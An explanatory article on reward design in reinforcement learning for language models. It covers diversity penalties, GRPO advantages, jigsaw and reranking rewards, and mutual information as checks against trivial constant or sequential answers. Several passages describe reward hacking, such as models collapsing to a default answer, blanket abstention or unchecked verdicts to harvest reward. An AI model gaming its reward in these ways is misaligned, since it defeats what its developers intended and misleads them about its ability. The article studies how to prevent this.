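# Diversity penalties against trivial answers: how reward terms stop a model from giving identical or sequential outputs

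## How a trivial answer earns reward, and what a penalty changes

A diversity penalty is a term in a training reward that lowers the score of outputs whose parts are identical, duplicated or arranged in a fixed pattern. Developers of language models use such terms in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The penalty is meant to discourage trivial answers. When an answer has several slots, a model can often earn part of the score without using the question, by putting the same value in every slot or by writing 1, 2, 3, 4. Training may then settle on that trivial answer because it scores higher than the model's early attempts at the task.

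Other remedies include giving zero reward to outputs outside an allowed set, balancing the training examples, and comparing each answer's reward with what the trivial answer would have earned. Most of the research appeared in 2025 and 2026 in papers on other subjects. Some of those papers don't compare the same model trained with and without the remedy, so they can't isolate its effect.

### Policies, structured outputs and rewards

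Researchers call the model in training a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) write the goal of training as maximizing J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the average reward R that outputs τ earn when the model has parameters θ. The formula doesn't require the output to depend on the input. A policy that gives the same answer to every input and earns a middling reward each time scores the same as one that reaches that average by solving half the problems and failing the rest.

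A structured output is an answer with fixed slots that a program can read. The blog post *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) describes a typical case in which a model reads military press releases from Afghanistan and fills in four fields: the date, the province, the type of event and the number of people detained. The scoring function returns zero if the output is not a readable record. Otherwise it returns the share of fields that match the answer key, so three correct fields out of four earn 0.75. This partial credit gives some guidance to a model that seldom gets a whole record right, but it also lets a model earn some reward on many records by giving the same answer every time.

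Rewards often have several parts. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) trained models on medical multiple-choice questions with a weighted sum that added a term for the right answer and subtracted terms for revealing the answer where the reasoning should be and for writing text outside the required format. They wanted to stop reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designer wanted. A diversity penalty is another term that can be subtracted in such a sum.

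For a single calculus problem, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives the exact answer a reward of 1.0, a known near miss 0.6, and anything else a score for partly correct reasoning. It then subtracts 0.3 if the response repeats steps without reaching the exact answer, because models under such rewards often repeat early steps that reliably earn partial credit. It also subtracts 0.5 if the response does not end with an answer in the required box. The total cannot fall below zero, so if a repetitive response has a reasoning score of 0.3 or less, a larger deduction for repetition would not change its reward.

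The training algorithm that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needs a second network to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them and subtracts the group's average from each score. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The result is called the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

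Take a form whose four correct entries are no, no, no, yes, and suppose that four sampled responses earn 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The average is 0.50, so the advantages are +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. If the best response was "no" in every field, the update makes that response more likely on this form. It can make it more likely on other forms as well, because one set of parameters handles them all. (The same sharing of parameters drives a model toward one answer for every question when the reward is agreement with the majority of its own samples, according to the analysis in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026).)

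If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Such groups are common in classification. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per example on a task of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and only 21.9% of the examples got both right and wrong responses. Once a model has collapsed until every response is "no" four times, a diversity penalty lowers each score in the group by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the penalty. Under GRPO, the penalty can therefore have an effect only while the model still produces some responses that avoid it.

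### A form with four yes/no fields

Suppose a form has four yes/no fields and "no" is the right entry 60% of the time in each. If partial credit is the only reward, a policy that always answers "no" earns 0.60 on average. A second policy that reads the form but gets only 57% of the entries right earns 0.57, which is 0.03 less than the policy that ignores the form.

Now subtract a penalty λ whenever all four entries are identical. The fixed answer always pays it and earns 0.60 − λ. The reading policy pays only when its own four entries happen to agree. If that is 15% of the time, it earns 0.57 − 0.15λ. It comes out ahead when

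0.57 − 0.15λ > 0.60 − λ, that is, when λ > 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 0.035.

A very small penalty is therefore enough to reverse the order. The penalty also has an upper limit, because on some forms the correct answer to all four fields is "no". A policy that answers such a form correctly earns 1 − λ, while one that deliberately gets one field wrong avoids the penalty and earns 0.75. If λ is above 0.25, the wrong answer earns more. If the fields are independent, about 13% of forms are all "no" and nearly 3% all "yes", so this problem would affect roughly one form in six.

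For an imperfect policy, the limit is much lower. Changing one entry reduces its chance of being right from 57% to 43%, which lowers the expected reward by 0.14 / 4 = 0.035. So at about the same λ that puts the reading policy ahead, that policy also earns more by altering a field whenever its entries agree, assuming it is no more accurate on those forms than on others.

A fixed answer can also avoid the penalty. A model that answers "no, no, no, yes" on every form still ignores the input, but its entries are not all identical, so it receives no penalty and earns (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.55.

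| λ | Always "no" | Always "no, no, no, yes" | Reading policy | Perfect policy, on a form that is truly all "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.570 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.560 | 0.550 | 0.564 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.555 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.70 |

The penalty therefore lowers the best trivial score only from 0.60 to 0.55, however large λ becomes. Above λ ≈ 0.13, the altered fixed answer even scores higher than the reading policy, unless the reading policy also learns to alter a field. A policy that read the form and got 54% right would score lower than a fixed answer at every value of λ.

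Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a comparison of this kind in real training runs. In one task, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. The verdict "correct" earns a fixed amount b with no check. The verdict "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails, which it does at some rate p. On a buggy function, the unchecked verdict always earns b, while trying to find a failing input earns pr on average. GRPO (in their version, without the division by the standard deviation) therefore favors the unchecked verdict when b is larger than pr. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed.

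In one of those tasks, grade-school mathematics, the trivial answer was "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost points. The rule predicts that a model that is right 70% of the time will abstain on everything once the deduction for a wrong answer exceeds about 2.3 points. Both runs with deductions far above that level collapsed into abstaining on everything, but one run with a deduction only slightly above it kept answering.

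They also found that the ratio pr/b can be set too high. When they raised it to 3, the two code models began to call correct programs buggy. After 100 training steps, the models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct, down from 80% and 74% beforehand. These are single runs, but they show the effect in the last column of the table, where a reward strong enough to stop a model from defaulting to the easy verdict also stops it from giving that verdict when it is true.

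Penalties can also add up to do the same damage. *RLNVR* (2025), a paper on training with unverified real-world feedback, combined separate deductions for echoing the prompt, low diversity, repetition and detected patterns with positive rewards of 0.1 to 0.8. The model fell back on echoing simple text as the safest output. *RLNVR* then cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and proposed a rule of thumb that the largest possible total penalty should stay below half of a typical positive reward. The rule comes from tuning one system, and the four-field form suggests that the safe limit depends on how accurate the model is.

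One way to avoid the conflict is to exempt cases in which the trivial answer could be right. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) does this in a protein-like toy task, where the model must produce a sequence whose hydrophobicity (its tendency to repel water) is the opposite of the input's on a scale from 0 to 1. Copying the input scores well near the midpoint, since the opposite of 0.5 is 0.5, so the reward deducts 2.0 for a copy only if the input is more than 0.1 from the midpoint. On the four-field form, the equivalent would be to penalize identical entries only when the entries in the answer key are not all identical, which would never penalize a perfect policy. A designer can also judge a whole batch at once. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) applies its correction only when more than 75% of the batch has collapsed to default labels.

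Changing the training data can directly reduce the reward a trivial answer earns. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to predict from discharge summaries whether a hospital patient would return. Only 22% did, so a model that always answers "no readmission" is right 78% of the time. GRPO compares responses to one query at a time and doesn't account for how common each class is, a weakness that *TARS* (2026) points out for image recognition. Zhou and colleagues therefore filled each batch with equal numbers from each class, which lowers the accuracy of always giving the same answer to 50%.

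They also trained a model without the balancing, and it predicted readmission in only 6% of cases. Its macro-F1, which weights both classes equally, was 0.586, compared with 0.652 with balancing and 0.620 before reinforcement learning. Balancing made almost no difference on their other two data sets, even though one had a class with only 11% of the examples. The model already scored above 0.8 on both, so giving a fixed answer would probably have gained it little.

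### Checks for patterns

A program has to detect a trivial answer before it can penalize it. For yes/no fields, it can test whether all entries agree. When each slot can take more values, a natural check is to divide the number of distinct values by the number of slots. The answer 3, 3, 3, 3 then scores one quarter, but the sequential answer 1, 2, 3, 4 scores 1. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, measure repetition as the share of neighboring entries that are equal, which is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. This measure suits the repetition they were studying, but as a general check it would also miss sequential answers.

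A penalty can catch both identical and sequential answers by testing whether the difference between consecutive entries is constant. The differences are 0, 0, 0 for 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 1 for 1, 2, 3, 4. The test also catches 4, 3, 2, 1. False alarms are rare when values can repeat, because only six of the 256 ways to fill four slots with the numbers 1 to 4 have a constant difference. They are more common when each number must appear exactly once, because two of the 24 possible orders have a constant difference. If the correct orders are random, the test wrongly penalizes one correct answer in twelve on average.

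A model that answers 2, 4, 1, 3 to every question still passes the constant-difference test, for the same reason that "no, no, no, yes" avoids the λ penalty. An answer is trivial because it does not vary with the input, which is impossible to determine from a single output.

Counting distinct outputs across several samples helps a little. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), the training program counts the distinct outputs among the samples for each question and gives less weight to questions with too few. This would detect a model that always answers 2, 4, 1, 3, but it would also give less weight to a question that the model answers correctly every time.

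### Mutual information

The general measure comes from information theory. Write X for the input and Y for the output. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Their difference is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

For any fixed answer, such as "no" in every field, "no, no, no, yes", or 2, 4, 1, 3, H(Y) and H(Y|X) are both zero, so the mutual information I(X;Y) is zero. A policy that fills in the form by tossing coins has a high H(Y), but knowing the input removes none of the uncertainty, so its mutual information is also zero. A perfect policy on the four-field form reaches about 3.9 bits if the fields are independent, since each 60/40 field carries 0.97 bits. A term that only rewards variety among the samples for one input can raise H(Y|X) without changing I(X;Y).

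In *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, Bridle, Heading and MacKay (1991) used mutual information as the training goal for a classifier that sorts data without labels. Such a classifier can be perfectly decisive by putting everything into one class. Mutual information blocks this, because over a data set it equals the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the outputs. The first term rewards using the classes evenly and the second rewards clear decisions, hence their phrase "firm but fair".

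They warned that any sharp and even division reaches the criterion's maximum, whether or not it follows natural classes. In their illustration, they drew 30 points from a single round cloud with no groups in it and gave the classifier ten classes. It cut the cloud into regions with roughly equal numbers of points. The four-field form shows the same weakness more clearly, because a policy that gives the opposite of the truth in every field also has 3.9 bits of mutual information but earns no reward. The measure can expose a trivial answer, but it needs an accuracy term as well.

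It also needs many inputs because it describes a policy, not a single response. For four yes/no fields, a program can count how often each of the 16 possible outputs occurs. Long texts require an approximation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write out their reasoning before acting. They found reasoning that varied from sample to sample but was much the same whatever the input. They computed how probable each piece of reasoning was under every prompt in the batch, then counted how often the prompt that produced it gave the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a model that ignores its input scores about 1.6%, the chance level.

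One version of Wang and colleagues' mutual information measure had a moderate rank correlation with final task performance (+0.39), while entropy, the more usual measure of diversity, had negative correlations of −0.11 to −0.14. They used mutual information to monitor training and did not include it in the reward.

### Reward hacking or best guess

Researchers differ on whether they call this kind of collapse reward hacking, and some use the term broadly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) treats the spread of one pattern across unrelated prompts as a main problem of hacking, and gives the example of a story-writing model that came to use the word "galactic" in almost every story. *Unhackable Temporal Rewarding for Scalable Video MLLMs* (2025) also applies the term to video models that describe a whole clip from one or two frames, although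 those models learned from captions by ordinary next-word prediction.

The formal definitions are narrower, and they disagree with each other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a measured reward and a true reward hackable if they rank two policies in opposite order. Whether that happens on the four-field form depends on what the designer wants. If the aim is the largest number of correct entries, always answering "no" is the better policy, 0.60 against 0.57, and the measured and true rewards agree. If the aim is for accuracy on the "yes" entries and accuracy on the "no" entries to count equally, the fixed answer scores 0.50, and a reading policy that is 57% accurate on both scores 0.57. The two rewards then rank the policies in opposite order, so the pair is hackable.

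That definition applies to nearly every pair of rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies that choose randomly among actions are allowed, the only exceptions are trivial, such as when one reward never varies or both rank all policies identically. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) objected that this is too restrictive to be useful, and that a mediocre result should not count as hacking. They proposed that the measured reward must correlate with the true one under some starting policy, and that hacking occurs if optimizing the measured reward leaves the true reward lower than it was under that starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the test as J_r(π*) < J_r(π_ref), where π* is the optimized policy and π_ref is the starting one.

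By this test, whether a model is hacking depends on where it started. If training turns a reading policy into a constant "no", its score on the balanced measure falls from 0.57 to 0.50, which counts as hacking. A model that began by guessing at random already scored 0.50, so the same change doesn't lower its score and isn't hacking. The readmission model that Zhou and colleagues trained without balancing does count as hacking if macro-F1 is the true aim, since its macro-F1 dropped from 0.620 to 0.586.

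The best evidence that a model can repeat itself without exploiting a reward comes from training that uses no reward. Gopalani and Hu used ordinary supervised learning to teach small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to compute sums over a sliding window. Within about 50 steps, the networks were repeating the same token, and about 80% of neighboring entries were equal. The repetition faded as the networks learned which inputs to attend to. When the researchers strengthened the correct attention pattern by hand, the networks repeated less and learned faster. The researchers saw the same tendency early in the training of two larger language models, Pythia and OLMo. Identical entries can therefore mean that a network has not yet learned the task. In that case, a penalty would suppress the repetition without teaching the task.

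Bottman and Oblomkov have the best evidence on the other side. In their main task, a model decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules, and answering "derivable" earns some reward even without a proof. Ten of their models collapsed to giving that answer almost every time. Before reinforcement learning began, they had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In the collapsed models, the probe still ranked a derivable case above an underivable one 92 to 99% of the time, so the activations still distinguished the two even though the answers rarely did. But the probe's original cutoff now misclassified most of the underivable cases, which means the activations had shifted along with the answers.

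These results are consistent because the models differed. The small transformers had not yet learned their task, while the logic models had been trained on theirs before receiving any reward. Calling every collapse hacking obscures this difference, which matters for choosing a remedy. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on harder logic problems with a fixed, rather low reward for honest verdicts, its honesty on underivable cases fell to between 4 and 15% in all three runs. They then trained the same starting model with a reward for valid proofs only, which raised its success rate from 66 to 77%, before applying the same low reward for honest verdicts. This time, its honesty stayed at or above 67% in all three runs.

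## Putting shuffled items in order: repeated indices and the default sequence

In an ordering task, a program shuffles some items, numbers them, and asks the model to list the numbers in the correct order. A model that ignores the items can write the same number in every slot, or write the default sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves the items in their shuffled order. Partial credit gives both answers some reward. The usual remedy is a validity check that gives zero reward to any list that repeats a number, but this check still accepts the default sequence.

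### The Visual Jigsaw reward

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs*, used ordering puzzles to train a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images. They cut a picture into a 3 × 3 grid, shuffled the nine tiles, and asked the model for the tile numbers in their original order, row by row. In a video version, the model had to put six clips back in chronological order. In a 3D version, it had to sort six marked points in a photograph from nearest to farthest. The program that makes each puzzle already has the answer, so nobody has to label anything.

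For a puzzle with K pieces, the accuracy reward is:

- 1 if every piece is in the right place;
- γ × (number of pieces in the right place) / K if the answer is a valid ordering but not the correct one;
- 0 if the answer is not a valid ordering, meaning that it does not use each number from 1 to K exactly once.

Wu and colleagues multiply the reward for partial matches by a discount γ of 0.2 so that the model does not overvalue them. The best incomplete answer to a nine-piece puzzle has seven tiles correct and two swapped, and it scores 0.2 × 7/9, or about 0.16. They give invalid orderings zero to prevent reward hacking, such as predicting the same index (piece number) for all positions. Responses that put the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags get a separate format reward of 0.2. A response with the wrong format gets nothing at all.

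They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, using GRPO with 16 sampled responses per puzzle. The training data came from 118,000 photographs, 100,000 videos and 300,000 sets of points from indoor scenes. They then tested the model on other visual tasks. Training on the image puzzles raised its scores on all 13 image benchmarks, by 1.1 to 6.1 points and by 3.2 on average. Training on the video puzzles raised its scores on every video benchmark. The largest gain, 17.1 points, was on a test of judging depth, which closely resembles the 3D puzzles used in training. A model that had settled on a trivial answer would have learned nothing about images, so these gains are good evidence that this one did not.

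Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training and hard puzzles with easy ones, but they did not train a model without the validity check, so their results are not evidence that the check prevented trivial answers. Partial credit was essential for the 3 × 3 puzzles. When only a perfect answer earned a reward, the model failed to learn the task. This is unsurprising, since a random ordering of nine tiles has a 1 in 362,880 chance of being correct. Removing partial credit would leave trivial answers with almost no reward, but it would also remove the signal that a model needs early in training.

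### What an uninformed answer earns

Suppose the reward is the share of pieces in the right place, with no discount and no validity check. The program shuffles the K pieces at random, so every order is equally likely.

A model that writes "5" in every slot gets exactly one slot right, because piece 5 belongs in only one place. Its reward is 1/K on every puzzle with K pieces, or 0.111 with nine pieces.

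A model that writes 1, 2, 3, … , K gets a slot right whenever a piece is in its original place. Each slot has a 1/K chance of that, so the expected number of correct slots is K × 1/K = 1, and the average reward is again 1/K. By the same argument, any answer that ignores the puzzle, including a random ordering, averages 1/K as long as its entries are numbers from 1 to K.

The rewards differ only in how much they vary. Repeating one index always fills exactly one slot correctly. With nine pieces, the default sequence and the random ordering each fill no slots correctly 37% of the time, one slot 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time.

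On the four-field form, always answering "no" scored well because "no" was usually right. Random shuffling removes that advantage because no fixed ordering is right more often than another, and a model scores above 1/K as soon as it places pieces slightly better than chance. Shuffling has the same effect as balancing the classes in a training set.

Standard GRPO can still slightly favor repeating an index. A response that repeats one index scores higher than a random ordering of nine pieces 37% of the time and lower 26% of the time, but their average scores are equal because the repeated index loses by larger margins than it wins. In a group of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation removes those margins, turning every win into +1 and every loss into −1. The repeated index then has an average advantage of about +0.10. The effect is much weaker in a group of 16.

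Partial information about the answer strengthens the incentive to repeat an index. Suppose a model can narrow tile 5 down to the top left or top middle slot, with equal probability, but has no information about the other eight tiles. If it puts 5 in both slots, exactly one is right. Any other tile has a 1/8 chance of being right in each of the remaining seven slots, so the expected total is 1 + 7/8 = 1.875 correct slots. A valid ordering can use 5 only once. The slot where the model puts it is right half the time, the neighboring slot 1/16 of the time, and the other seven 1/8 of the time each, for an expected total of about 1.44. Without a validity check, the model would earn about 30% more by repeating the 5.

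The check blocks the crude answer that Wu and colleagues had in mind, and it also stops a partly trained model from hedging. Hedging would otherwise raise the model's reward while producing lists that are unusable as orderings.

### How strong the validity check is

In Visual Jigsaw, the check only slightly lowers the reward for repeating an index. A response that repeats an index inside the correct tags still gets 0.2 for format. A random valid ordering gets the same 0.2 plus an average of 0.2 × 1/9, or about 0.022, which is small compared with the 1.2 given for a perfect answer.

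GRPO enlarges the gap between the repeated index and the average guess. While every response in a group has the correct format and none solves the puzzle, the rewards differ only in steps of 0.022. The number of correct slots in a random ordering has a standard deviation of one, so the repeated index scores about one standard deviation below the average guess. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns this small gap into a substantial negative advantage. The discount γ has no effect at this stage because it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation equally. It starts to matter when a group contains a perfect answer.

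The default sequence passes the check and earns an average of 0.022, like any other valid guess. If every response in a group is 1, 2, 3, … , 9, they all earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. The Visual Jigsaw prompt shows the answer format with the ordering 5, 1, 3, 7, 9, 2, 4, 8, 6, which a model could also copy for every picture and still pass.

Three similar projects give partial credit for jigsaw puzzles but treat repeated indices differently. *Jigsaw-R1* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward equal to the share of correct indices, without a discount. Its format reward of 0.5 requires the right number of integers, arranged in a grid, but the stated rules do not require them to be different. *SSL-R1* (Xie, Tonioni and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reward proportional to the number of correct indices. Its format reward of 0.2 concerns only the tags around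 the reasoning and the answer.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, put their rule against repetition in the format reward. An answer earns 1 point for format only if it lists the digits 0 to 8 without repeats. A perfect answer earns another point, and the share of correct digits earns up to one more. As they describe it, an answer that repeats a digit loses the format point, but the repeated digit keeps its 1/9 of partial credit.

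The table shows the score each reward gives on a nine-piece puzzle if the tags are correct and the parts are simply added together. The "Default sequence" values are averages over random puzzles.

| Reward | Rule against repeats | Same index nine times | Default sequence | Perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Jigsaw, Wu and colleagues | Zero for accuracy | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| Jigsaw-R1, Wang and colleagues | None stated | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
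| SSL-R1, Xie and colleagues | None stated | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zero for format | 0.11 | 1.11 | 3.00 |

Under the rule in the bottom row, a repeated index lowers the reward by a full point, far more than the 0.02 in Visual Jigsaw. None of the four rewards scores the default sequence lower than a guess.

A model can learn from this kind of puzzle under a reward with no stated rule against repeats. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B only to order patches, and its average on the 13 image benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used rose from 54.9 to 56.8. But Wu and colleagues used a larger model, so comparing the two projects' gains would not show whether a check for repeats is needed.

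Jigsaw-R1 is harder to interpret. Its models went from near-random guessing to near-perfect accuracy on two-piece puzzles. In most of the work, however, the model answers questions about the relative position of two pieces with a single letter, so there is no list in which to repeat anything. Wu and colleagues report that the method struggled with full 2 × 2 puzzles. Nobody has tested whether the missing check contributed to that difficulty.

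Before training, GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL solved none of Zhang and colleagues' nine-piece puzzles and put about 1/9 of the pieces in the right place. Any trivial answer would get the same 1/9, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the models were guessing or giving a default sequence. After 27,360 training steps, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions went from solving none of the test puzzles to solving 66% and 75%, with a reward that never scored the default sequence lower than any other guess.

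### When the starting order is already good

The default sequence is a greater danger when the items do not arrive in random order. In a search engine, for example, a fast keyword method such as BM25 finds and ranks 100 passages, which a language model then reads and reorders. If the keyword ranking is good, the model can score well by returning the list unchanged.

In *REARANK*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for this task. They measured each ranking with NDCG@10, which gives the top ten passages a single score from 0 to 1. It divides each passage's relevance by log₂(i + 1), where i is its position, so a passage in third place counts half as much as it would in first. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the sum for an ideal ranking.

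Their results show that an unchanged list can score higher than a reordered one. On a test set called Signal, the BM25 order scored 33.1 on a 100-point scale. Reordering the passages with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B lowered the score to 31.7, and using a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lowered it to 32.5. Of the eight language models they compared, only GPT-4 and the trained REARANK model improved on the BM25 order. On most of the other test sets, reordering helped a great deal.

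The REARANK reward measures each new ranking against the starting one:

r_rank = (r_new − r_start) / (r_best − r_start).

Here r_new is the NDCG@10 of the model's ranking, r_start is that of the list it received, and r_best is the highest score that any ordering of those passages could reach. If the model returns the list unchanged, r_new equals r_start and the ranking reward is zero. A perfect ranking earns 1, and a ranking worse than the original earns less than zero. The total reward is 0.8 × r_rank plus 0.1 for each of two format requirements. An unchanged list in the right format therefore earns 0.2. (If the starting list is already ideal, the formula divides zero by zero for an unchanged list, so a program has to handle that case separately.)

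GRPO largely cancels this apparent remedy for the default order, because all the responses in a group start from the same list and so have the same r_start and r_best. Suppose a list starts at 0.50 and could reach 0.90, and four responses score 0.50, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50.

| Response | NDCG@10 | Minus group average | r_rank | Minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List unchanged | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
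| Better order | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| Slightly better order | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Different order, same score | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

The differences in the last column are all 2.5 times those for raw NDCG@10. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes that factor, so the advantages are identical. Until every response has the right format, the scaled reward can still have some effect, because it changes how much a better ranking counts relative to a formatting error.

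The same argument applies to jigsaw puzzles. Subtracting 1/K from every reward would give an uninformed answer an average reward of zero, but it would not change any of the advantages.

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the ranking reward, with scores averaged over groups of search benchmarks:

| Ranking reward | TREC-DL | BEIR | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.5 | 50.1 | 15.0 |
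| NDCG@10 alone | 70.9 | 53.2 | 16.7 |
| NDCG@10 minus the starting score | 71.5 | 54.0 | 17.2 |
| Full formula | 72.0 | 54.6 | 17.7 |

They attribute the weaker results for plain NDCG@10 to its high variance, and those for the simple difference to its small scale. But plain NDCG@10 and the simple difference should give identical advantages if the program normalizes rewards within each group, as they describe. The 0.5 to 0.8 point difference between these two rewards' results may then be ordinary variation between training runs. The full formula's lead over the simple difference is no larger, at 0.5 to 0.6 points, so the comparison gives little reason to think that measuring against the starting order improved the model. Most of the gain appears with any of the three rewards.

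### Making the comparison count

A baseline for the trivial answer can affect training if the algorithm normalizes across many prompts at once. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about first-person video in *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models*. They were concerned that a model might treat a video as an unordered set of frames. For each question, the model answered once with the frames shuffled, and they subtracted that answer's reward from the reward of every answer given with the frames in order, so a positive result means the correct order helped.

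They then normalize over all the responses in a batch. Suppose the batch has two questions with eight responses each. The first is about the color of a cup. A single frame is enough to answer it, so the model gets it right in all eight responses and also when the frames are shuffled. After the subtraction, all eight rewards are zero. The second is about what the person did next, and the answer depends on the order of the frames. The model gets it wrong with shuffled frames and right in four of the eight responses, so the rewards are four ones and four zeros.

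The cup question would produce no training signal within its own group. Across the batch, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the four correct answers about what happened next get an advantage of +1.73. All the other responses get −0.58, including the eight correct answers about the cup.

In an ordering task, if a model always returned one particular list unchanged, the model would learn nothing from that group under GRPO, whatever reward the unchanged list received. With normalization over the batch, the group would get a negative advantage whenever the model improved on other lists, and the update would make the unchanged list less likely.

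In the cup question, the update makes correct answers less likely only because the model could also have found them by a shortcut. Xu and colleagues accept this drawback because they want questions that do not depend on order to have less influence. The equivalent in a ranking task would be a list that arrives in nearly perfect order, which the model should leave alone. A designer could limit the damage by dropping such lists from the training data.

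They report better results than GRPO on five benchmarks of first-person video. The comparison changes both the reward and the normalization, so it shows the benefit of the two changes combined. The algebra suggests that neither change would achieve the same result alone, since the subtraction has no effect under group normalization.

### Changing the example in the prompt

Designers can also remove a default answer from the prompt. Anupam, Lal and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReason*, trained small models to put shuffled images from robot recordings in chronological order. Their prompt shows the answer format with an example such as [3, 1, 2]. A model can copy a fixed example for every question, so they used a different random example for each training question to help prevent this. They also asked the model to write out its reasoning before the final list, partly to overcome any bias toward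 a default order.

Randomizing the example changes how copying generalizes. With a fixed example, every lucky success reinforces the same string, which then becomes more likely on all questions. Random examples spread that reinforcement over different strings. Copying is still rewarded just as often, because a copied ordering of three images is right one time in six whether the example is fixed or random.

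A model could still learn to copy the example. Its answers would then vary from prompt to prompt and have high mutual information with the prompt, even though the model ignored the images. A designer who uses mutual information to detect collapse would have to measure it between the answers and the images alone.

The reward in *RoboReason* is based on Kendall's τ, which compares pairs of items. For n items, it is

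τ = 1 − 2 × (number of pairs in the wrong order) / (number of pairs).

A perfect ordering gets a τ of 1 and a reversed one gets −1. Any fixed ordering gets half the pairs right on average, so its average τ is zero. This reward gives more guidance than counting correct slots. With five images, for example, a model that puts the last one first and keeps the others in order gets no slots right but six of the ten pairs.

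The formula needs a validity check, though. Anupam and colleagues also describe the reward as the share of pairs in the correct order, which ranks valid orderings the same way as the formula. For the list 2, 2, 2, the two can give opposite results. No pair is in the correct order, so the share is zero, but no pair is reversed either, so a program that counts only reversed pairs would return τ = 1, the highest possible reward. Whoever writes such a reward has to decide how to treat ties or reject them before scoring.

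The results are weak evidence on whether random examples prevented collapse. After training on 700 examples, Qwen2-VL-2B ordered three images correctly in 65 of the 300 test cases (21.7%), up from 52 (17.3%). SmolVLM2 rose from 13.0% to 17.0%, which is close to the 16.7% expected from either random guessing or a completely collapsed model that always answers 1, 2, 3.

The same models learned two other tasks much better. Qwen2-VL-2B went from 15.7% to 66.0% when it sorted three objects by distance from the camera, and from 16.0% to 67.7% when it sorted them from left to right. The prompts for those tasks had no randomized example and asked for object names instead of image numbers. Anupam and colleagues did not run the chronological task with a fixed example, so we can't tell whether randomization helped a little or not at all. The main obstacle was probably the task's difficulty, since GPT-5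 scored only about 48% on it.

### Deducting points for a default answer

The remaining option is to specify the trivial answer and subtract points for it. Such a penalty can easily fail to catch the answers it targets, as the 2.0-point deduction for copying in the protein task from *Compute Aligned Training* shows.

Write h for the input's hydrophobicity and y for the output's. The target is 1 − h, and the reward before the deduction is

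10 × exp(−(y − (1 − h))² / 0.05).

The program applies the deduction if y is within 0.1 of h and h is more than 0.1 from the midpoint of 0.5. A protein with an entirely different sequence but a similar hydrophobicity therefore counts as a copy. A perfect answer never triggers the deduction, because when h is that far from the midpoint, the target is at least 0.2 from h.

For an input of 0.7, the target is 0.3. A copy misses the target by 0.4 and earns 0.4 points, or −1.6 after the deduction. A model that always produces proteins with a hydrophobicity of 0.5 misses by only 0.2 and earns 4.5 points, and it avoids the deduction because 0.5 is not within 0.1 of 0.7. For every input, 0.5 is half as far from the target as a copy is and never triggers the deduction.

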